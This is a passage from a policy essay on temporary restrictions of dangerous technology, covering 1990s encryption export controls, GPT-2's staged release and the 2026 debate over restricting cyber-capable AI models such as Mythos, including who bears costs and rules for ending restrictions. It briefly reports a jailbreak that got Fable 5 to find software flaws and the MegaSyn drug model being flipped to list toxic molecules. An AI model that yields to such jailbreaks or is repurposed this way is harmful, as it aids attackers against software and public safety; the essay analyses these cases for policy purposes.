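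In 1992 the government agreed to approve exports quickly if the secret key was no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys and therefore the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which a personal computer of the time could try in a month or so. A 56-bit key takes about 65,000 (2^16) times as much work, or more than 5,000 years on the same computer. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Two months later the government relaxed the rules on 56-bit exports, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

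The controls weakened security inside the United States as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and that most did not want the expense of a second version for the home market. Many Americans therefore used software with encryption weak enough to export. The industry group CCIA (2000) said its members unanimously believed that the controls had, on balance, weakened electronic security. Those companies had money at stake, but a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, had also concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

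Some of this damage outlasted the controls. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the old export-strength keys and that an attacker could make them use one.

The government did try to prepare for widespread strong encryption. In 1993 it introduced the Clipper system, which used 80-bit keys but left copies of them with federal agencies so that investigators could read the messages. Hardly anyone adopted it. In 1996 the government offered easier exports to companies that promised to develop something similar, but this failed too. A 1994 law that makes phone companies build wiretapping into their networks has lasted, but it doesn't help investigators read messages that the sender has encrypted. Investigators could still learn a lot from who contacts whom, which encryption usually doesn't hide.

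Strong encryption spread despite the export controls. Philip Zimmermann's free email program, Pretty Good Privacy, used much longer keys than the rules allowed. MIT Press printed its source code as a book, in type that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not challenge the publication. Programmers in other countries could also add encryption to any open-source software that left the United States without it. According to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the controls were already becoming less effective at stopping the spread by the early 1990s.

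The US limits on encryption exports ended for commercial and political reasons. Online trade needed encryption, European governments were loosening their own rules, and a bill to relax the American ones had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. In September 1999 the administration gave in before the House could vote. The new rules of January 2000 allowed companies to export encryption with keys of any length, after a technical review, to most customers outside countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The government kept its power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

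Diffie and Landau judge that the policy held back encryption for forty of its fifty years. That probably gives the policy too much credit, because encryption had other reasons to spread slowly for much of that time. By their own account, nearly all the customers in the early decades were governments, and later encryption remained hard to build into other systems and was of little use until most people had it. The policy's effect is clearer in the 1990s, when companies shipped 40-bit products while that was the limit and stronger ones when the limit rose. But the people who waited for stronger encryption were mostly ordinary customers who used whatever came with their software, while criminals could download Zimmermann's program. Commey found the same problem with withholding AI models.

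### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text, but released only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and abusive posts or to impersonate others. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. According to Fortune (2025), critics called the fears overblown and suspected a publicity stunt.

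The delay was short, and other developers could have ended it at any time. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some groups with similar models, including Hugging Face, chose to hold back their largest versions too. Later that month, two young computer scientists published their own copy of the full model.

OpenAI used the nine months to have four research organisations study misuse, bias and detection. It also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text. The detector was not accurate enough to use alone, since OpenAI thought a practical one might need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

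The feared harm did not appear at the expected scale after November either, when anyone could download the full model, so the restriction cannot explain its absence. Jack Clark, who helped make OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, looked back on it in *Import AI* in 2024. He wrote that all the predicted misuses had happened, but mostly years later, with much better models, and so far with less effect than he had expected. He suspects that withholding the model made more people want to copy it. He also estimated that training it cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and at most $500 five years later. Those figures imply that the cost fell just under threefold a year, close to the rates that Pilz and colleagues reported for other models.

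### Time used and time lost

| Case | Who had to wait | How long | What people built meanwhile | How it ended | Did the restriction cause the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear monopoly | Every other country | 4 years | More bombs; no international control | Soviet test | Partly; building the industry took most of the time |
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers, by consent | 7 months, longer for some work | Containment rules, weakened bacteria, safety tests | Agreed rules, later relaxed | Yes |
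| H5N1 experiments | Flu researchers, by consent | 1 year | First US dual-use policy | Researchers resumed | Yes for new experiments; the papers came out anyway |
| US funding pause | Federally funded researchers | 3 years 2 months | A risk study and a review panel | Review replaced the pause | Yes for those projects; unclear for the capability |
| US suspension of 2025 | Federally funded researchers | Nearly 15 months by late July 2026 | A new policy, ten months late | Permanent funding ban, with review of borderline work | Yes for those projects; unclear for the capability |
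| Encryption exports | Foreign customers and, in effect, many Americans | Decades, to January 2000 | Clipper, which failed; a wiretapping law | Commercial and political pressure | Partly; mostly in the 1990s |
| GPT-2 | Everyone outside OpenAI and its partners | 9 months | Misuse studies and an unreliable detector | Planned full release | Barely |

These cases cannot show how often temporary restrictions succeed. They were chosen because they are famous and well documented, which favours restrictions that ended in dramatic success or failure and leaves out those that worked quietly or collapsed before anybody noticed them. In two of the cases, the danger was also much smaller than people had feared, so a good outcome is little evidence that the restriction worked.

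The restrictions differed in who had to do the work needed to lift them. Berg's committee named the experiments that had to stop, the work required before they could restart, and the people who should do it. The scientists who were waiting could do much of that work themselves and had good reason to finish it. Mozilla was in a similar position when it used Mythos Preview to repair its own browser. Under the 2025 order, by contrast, White House officials had to write the policy while scientists elsewhere waited, and the suspension continued when the officials missed their deadline.

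International control and Clipper had a different weakness, because each depended on people who had good reasons to refuse. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still held the only atomic bombs, and customers would have had to buy encryption that the government could read. More time would probably not have saved either plan. By contrast, any laboratory could use Curtiss's weakened bacteria once he had made them, and the bacteria would die outside the laboratory whether or not the scientists there had supported the halt.

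## Who bears the cost of a restriction, and when should it end?

The biologists who stopped their DNA experiments in 1974 were mostly restricting themselves. Restrictions on AI models put much of the burden on people who had no part in the decision, such as those at a small software company that can't get the best tool for finding flaws in its own code. How heavy a burden is reasonable depends partly on how long it lasts. People who agree that AI could help terrorists still disagree about whether to restrict access to it permanently, for a year or two, or hardly at all.

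### For good, for a while, or hardly at all

Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls with no end date, because of how much damage a small group could do. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. Unlike the gas, a virus spreads by itself, and defenders would need time to develop a cure. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it favours attackers, they would restrict it if it could cause a catastrophe, but consider it debatable whether to restrict it if the harm would stay local.

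Hendrycks and colleagues propose controls on chips, model weights and the behaviour of models on sale. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences that record where each chip goes, and a chip could stop working if somebody moved it to a forbidden country. Developers would protect weights from terrorists and from employees who want to publish them. They would not try to protect them from a superpower's spies, which could take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies rely on. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to have dangerous models too, and think it would guard them for its own sake, just as rival powers have cooperated to keep nuclear material from terrorists. They also want countries to agree never to publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

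Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind permanent control, including that a single attack could kill millions. But she argues that the controls would have to become more invasive as the capability got cheaper, and would still fail. She supports short delays that lengthen the adaptation buffer, the time available to prepare before the capability spreads. Adaptation is also more practical, because a state government or a start-up can strengthen defences without waiting for a treaty, while permanent control can fail everywhere if one country refuses to cooperate.

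The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put resilience first, which they describe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) as preparing in advance so that shocks cause less harm. Like Toner, they expect governments would have to keep adding controls, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium and the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. In a 2026 essay for the same institute, they ask supporters of such controls where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict the movement of AI researchers between countries.

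Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for a measure if it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 did all three. Their best example of the alternative to restriction is software testing. For years, free tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, for example by feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until it crashes. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders knew their own systems better and paid for much of the tools' development, and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's early years were rough, with 15-year-olds bringing down major shopping sites.

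They also admit that governments are bad at building resilience. Building it requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and schools to act together, while a president can restrict a company with one order. This weakens their case in the short run, because the practical alternative to a restriction may be no new protection.

### Where they really disagree

All three positions are compatible with giving defenders a short head start. Kapoor and Narayanan write that testing models before release could help defenders if governments do it well. All three also support screening DNA orders. The main disagreement is about what should happen after the first year or two.

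They disagree partly because they have different expectations of how fast the technology will spread. For hacking, the evidence supports Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor. Open models have trailed closed ones by roughly half a year, and permanent control would have required stopping Z.ai, a Chinese company, from publishing GLM-5.3. China did not prevent that release, though it may want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Biological skills have spread more slowly so far. Most beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial failed with or without AI.

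They also concern different attackers. Computer worms have cost billions of dollars, and companies learned from them and improved their defences. A society can't safely learn from a pandemic that kills a large share of its people. If one attacker could start such a pandemic, even a restriction that stopped only half of the attempts would be very valuable. That makes every year of delay valuable, but it doesn't make permanent control more feasible.

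The two sides disagree about whether defence can catch up, and each relies on examples that suit it. Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about software whose makers find and repair flaws quickly, though they agree that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended. Hendrycks and colleagues write about engineered viruses and about power and water systems, which may run unrepaired software for decades. Much of the disagreement disappears when both sides discuss the same target. A browser that updates itself every week needs a much shorter head start than a power grid, and a country without respirators has little defence against a new virus, however long the head start was.

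### What a restriction blocks besides misuse

Nearly every measure against misuse also gets in the way of honest users. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and suggest judging a measure by multiplying two ratios:

(harm from misuse ÷ value of good use) × (share of misuse prevented ÷ share of good use lost)

A restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys if the ratio of the first to the second is above 1. Suppose an AI tool does $1 million of good a year and $500,000 of harm. A filter that stops 80 per cent of the misuse and 5 per cent of the good use prevents $400,000 of harm and destroys $50,000 of value, a ratio of 8. Limiting the tool to a small vetted group stops 95 per cent of the misuse but also 90 per cent of the good use, which prevents $475,000 of harm and destroys $900,000 of value, a ratio of about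 0.5.

| Measure | Harm prevented | Good use lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | $400,000 | $50,000 | 8 |
| Vetted group only | $475,000 | $900,000 | 0.53 |

The filter is clearly better here. If misuse instead does $50 million of harm, the vetted group is the better choice, even though it scores only 53 and the filter scores 800. It prevents $7.5 million more harm than the filter and loses only $850,000 more good use. The score can therefore show whether a measure is worth having, but not which of two measures is better. The example also shows why a restriction that would be foolish for a tool that writes spam may be sensible for one that helps make viruses.

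Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer measures that take effect after somebody has acted, because more facts are available by then. The police know much more after a break-in than a developer does when it sees a request for ways to hack a network. Restricting the capability itself makes more sense when the harm would be very large, later measures don't work well enough, and the restriction can leave most honest users unaffected.

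Anderljung and Hazell discuss restricting MegaSyn, an AI system for discovering drugs. In 2021 two researchers set it to reward toxic molecules instead of penalising them. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed over 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell propose running such systems on the developer's computers, blocking the most toxic results, and letting researchers who work on antidotes apply for an exception. Most drug researchers would lose very little. But MegaSyn's makers built it from public data and software, so a skilled chemist could build another. Anderljung and Hazell still think it is worth reducing the number of people who can do this, but they expect controls on ordering and making the chemicals to matter more.

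### Who goes without

A restriction hurts some honest users far more than others, and this difference is lost when the trade-off treats good use as one total. In April 2026, Waters pointed out in *Anthropic's Mythos cyber scare signals the economics of AI scarcity* that a software company without access to Mythos Preview would be at a disadvantage against a rival that could call its product "Mythos-vetted". Small firms are the least likely to be invited early, and may not be able to afford the model if they are. Alex Stamos, who organised the experts' letter against the June shutdown, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, that Palo Alto Networks had spent about $1 million running Mythos on its code. Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits for its partners. Split equally among the 200 or so organisations that eventually joined,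 that is $500,000 each, about half of Palo Alto's bill. Lifting the restriction would therefore not have given every small firm the same protection as a large one.

The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* presented the programme as a way to give volunteer maintainers security tools that only organisations with large budgets had been able to afford. According to Liverton Security's *Project Glasswing and Cybersecurity*, Daniel Stenberg of curl complained that the programme left out many projects the internet depends on. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 8, 2026*, wrote that he had been promised access but that the roll-out had stalled.

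By November curl had joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects on its own computers and sends the maintainers what it finds. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that he doesn't think Anthropic officially says which model it uses or how often it repeats the scan. The service gives maintainers most of the defensive benefit without giving anyone the ability to attack other people's software. However, maintainers can't direct the search, and they still have to find time for the repairs.

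Defenders outside the United States had to wait for a foreign company, and then its government, to give them access. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported in May that European banks, software companies and governments could not test their defences with Mythos. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank were among those demanding access. Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. Months of negotiation and the American export order followed. When ENISA began testing Mythos 5, it still couldn't use the newer version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain's AISI reportedly didn't have 5.1 either.

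These delays also give other countries a reason to build on models that nobody can withdraw. *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, warned that the United States could revoke India's access on a whim and urged India to rely on open models instead. It cited a study in which a group of open models working together found ten unknown flaws in Google Chrome. If that finding is right, excluded defenders lose less than they fear, but the restriction also does less to hold back attackers. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* likewise argues that European defenders need alternatives to American models. As countries spend more on such alternatives, a comparable model is likely to become free to download sooner.

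Independent researchers lose the chance to check whether the restriction is justified. Anderljung and Hazell warn that if academics can't use the best models, society will understand less about those models' limits and effects. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when only a few companies can build such models, only their employees have the deep access that some safety research needs. Waters notes that Anthropic didn't fully disclose the tests behind its warning about Mythos, which made the warning hard for others to confirm. Unlike a small firm's lost sales, this loss can make the restriction harder to end, because outsiders can't show that it should end unless they can test the model.

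### Does it protect the public or the largest companies?

Critics suspect that security is sometimes an excuse for restrictions. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, which is mainly about chip controls, complains that AI policy often confuses national security with "incumbent protection". An opinion article in Business Standard, *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, claims more broadly that most of the trade restrictions governments have recently justified on security grounds were really meant to protect their own industries. But it says it may be too soon to assume the same about AI.

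Narayanan and Kapoor worry about concentrating control in a few companies, even if everyone's motives are good. If thousands of products depend on the same few models, one weakness can expose all of them, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Controls that rely on a handful of companies also fail badly if someone steals one company's model weights. And whoever controls access decides which banks, hospitals and countries can prepare for an attack.

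Anthropic can partly answer the suspicion that it restricted access out of self-interest. Its early partners included Google and Microsoft, which build competing models, and it gave away a lot of expensive computing. But it reportedly lacked the computing power for a general release anyway, and Waters thinks outsiders can't tell how much of such a decision is caution and how much is self-interest.

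Judging a restriction's effect on competition doesn't require settling the question of motive. When a company limits access to its own model, competitors remain free to build another, as Z.ai did. A rule that makes every developer get permission before releasing a model is far more useful to incumbents, who can afford lawyers and already know the officials. Published entry criteria and a right of appeal would make either kind of restriction harder to abuse. So would a credible commitment to end it, since a company gains much less from six months of exclusive access than from a permanent privilege.

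Some concentration of control may still be worth accepting in biology, because a model that can design a pandemic virus is less dangerous if five companies control it than if everybody has it. That argument is much weaker for a tool that finds software flaws, because thousands of organisations need it to repair their own code.

### Four ways to end a restriction

Anderljung and Hazell's three conditions for beginning a restriction also suggest when to end it. A restriction has lost its purpose if the harm turns out to be small, if other defences have become good enough, or if it now affects almost only honest users. It is hard to turn this into a rule that someone can apply.

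Suppose only vetted people may use two models, one that can coach a beginner through making a known pandemic virus and another that can build working attacks on web browsers, as Mythos Preview could.

| Rule | The virus model becomes public | The browser-attack model becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | After three years | After six months |
| Comparable capability is free | When beginners do as well in a laboratory with a free model | When a free model builds about as many attacks on the same test |
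| Safeguard target | When essential workers have good respirators and major airports monitor for new viruses | When the model can't break the latest version of any major browser in two days |
| Renewal on fresh evidence | After any year in which nobody shows that the restriction still prevents harm | After any three months in which nobody shows this |

**A fixed date** is easy to understand and pushes everyone to prepare, but somebody has to choose it before knowing the important facts. If Anthropic had promised in April to end its restriction after six months, the restriction would have ended on 7 October, 40 days after anyone could download GLM-5.3. A 90-day limit would have ended on 6 July, before any comparable free model existed and while most of the reported open-source flaws were probably still unrepaired. For the virus model, three years might be too short, because stockpiling respirators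 could take five.

A restriction can also outlast its deadline. The 2025 suspension of funding for dangerous biological research did so because the deadline applied only to the officials' paperwork. If policymakers want a restriction to end on a set date, they have to write into it that it lapses on that date if nobody acts.

**Waiting for a comparable free model** avoids guessing when to end a restriction. Once criminals can download an equivalent, vetting prevents little misuse but still inconveniences honest users. This rule works best when applied to one function at a time. Stamos pointed out that the jailbreak behind the June shutdown got Fable 5 to find single flaws but did not unlock Mythos's ability to search a huge program for hours and then build a complete attack. A developer could release the ability to find single flaws long before the ability to build full attacks.

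The choice of test can change the end date by months. When GLM-5.3 came out, it had caught up with Mythos Preview on Anthropic's browser-attack test, but not by Epoch AI's broader estimate. A developer that wants to sell its restricted model has a reason to prefer the test on which its competitor looks strongest. In biology, a free model might match the restricted one on exam questions long before it helps beginners as much in a laboratory. The last large trial of such help took eight weeks, not counting planning and analysis.

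This rule also does not depend on whether defenders are ready. The least careful developer in the world decides when the restriction ends for everyone. If governments successfully banned open models with dangerous biological skills, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, the condition might never be met, and the restriction would then be permanent. Even if the condition is met, only the restriction on the model should end. Screening of DNA orders should continue, because it would be more useful once more people had the instructions.

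**A safeguard target** ends a restriction when the protective work it allowed time for has reached a set level, but it is easy to choose a bad target. Suppose the restriction on Mythos Preview had been due to end when maintainers had repaired 90 per cent of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. In September the ledger listed 7.4 per cent as repaired. By November the figure had fallen to 3 per cent because new reports had far outpaced repairs, so searching harder for flaws would have delayed the end of the restriction.

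Lifting the restriction only when the model can no longer break current software avoids this problem, but may lift it too late. In the early autumn, GLM-5.3 could break each new version of Firefox, so a stronger restricted model probably could have too. Under this rule, its developer would have had to keep it from honest users even after attackers had a free model that could break Firefox.

The biological target could take even longer to meet, because the people who want access can't meet it themselves. A virologist can't buy respirators for a whole country's essential workers, and if the government never pays for them, the restriction would stay in place forever. The stopping rule based on yearly costs has the same weakness. A sensible target would therefore come with a budget and a named agency responsible for meeting it.

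**Renewal on fresh evidence** means that a restriction lapses unless its supporters show that it still prevents harm. Under the other rules, except a properly written end date, the restriction continues if nobody acts. For the browser-attack model, supporters could run it and the best free model on current software every few months and publish the difference in results.

The virus model is a harder case because the required standard of proof could determine the result in advance. If renewal required a statistically significant result from a trial like the one in 2025, a model that doubled beginners' odds of success would lose its restriction 64 per cent of the time. Officials could renew the restriction forever if they only had to say that the model might help somebody, or if they could rely on secret evidence that no outsider can challenge.

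Renewal still seems the best basis for both models, but the terms should differ. For the browser-attack model, short periods and a demanding standard for renewal are reasonable, because tests are quick and a developer can often limit the damage from a mistake with an update. The virus model needs longer periods and a lower standard, because trials are slow and nobody can undo a pandemic. In either case, a comparable free model should trigger an immediate review, even if the current period has months left.

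### Who should decide?

The developer has to make the first decision, because for a while nobody else knows what its model can do. The developer can also act within hours. But it profits from the model, chooses which test results to publish, and may gain from keeping a competitor out or from exaggerating the danger. These conflicts of interest make it poorly suited to decide when the restriction should end.

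A government can require every company to follow the same rule and can use secret intelligence about attackers, but it may lack the right legal power. Théodore Christakis, who studies AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, examined the June order in *The Anthropic episode*. He thinks American officials probably wanted the models offline for everyone but had no clear power to order that. Export controls were the strongest tool available, which would explain why the order depended on nationality. Christakis also criticises the process, reportedly a 90-minute ultimatum based on undisclosed evidence. A narrower law could let officials pause a model for everyone for a few days, provided they give reasons that a court can review.

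Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that most agencies know enough to license AI models, since the best safeguards change every year. They would require government testing but otherwise rely on liability. If someone used a model to cause great harm, the law would presume that its developer was partly responsible. This gives the developer a reason to keep improving its safeguards without waiting for instructions. Liability works less well for the worst cases, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a developer close to bankruptcy has little to lose.

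An independent body would have less to gain from keeping or lifting a restriction. Liverton Security describes a longer-term proposal for such a body, which would bring companies and governments together to run large AI security projects such as Glasswing. The EU plans to set criteria for independent evaluators by 2027, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges*. But evaluators depend on developers for access, and even AISI, which belongs to a friendly government, reportedly didn't get access to Mythos 5.1. Without a legal right to test the restricted model, an independent body could judge only what the company chose to show it.

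A developer could restrict access to a model on its own for a few months. To extend the restriction, it would have to give outside evaluators the model and let them publish their results. A public authority would then decide whether to extend it, subject to appeal. That authority should not be an agency that uses the same model for its own hacking, because such an agency benefits when flaws in other people's software go unfixed.

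Foreign defenders have no say in who gets access. Access to the best models depends on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions", according to the EU's action plan, as reported by The Record. The European Commission and ENISA are due to finish a blueprint for access by the end of 2026, but the action plan has no legal force. European banks and hospitals would still need an American company to share its model and the American government to allow it.
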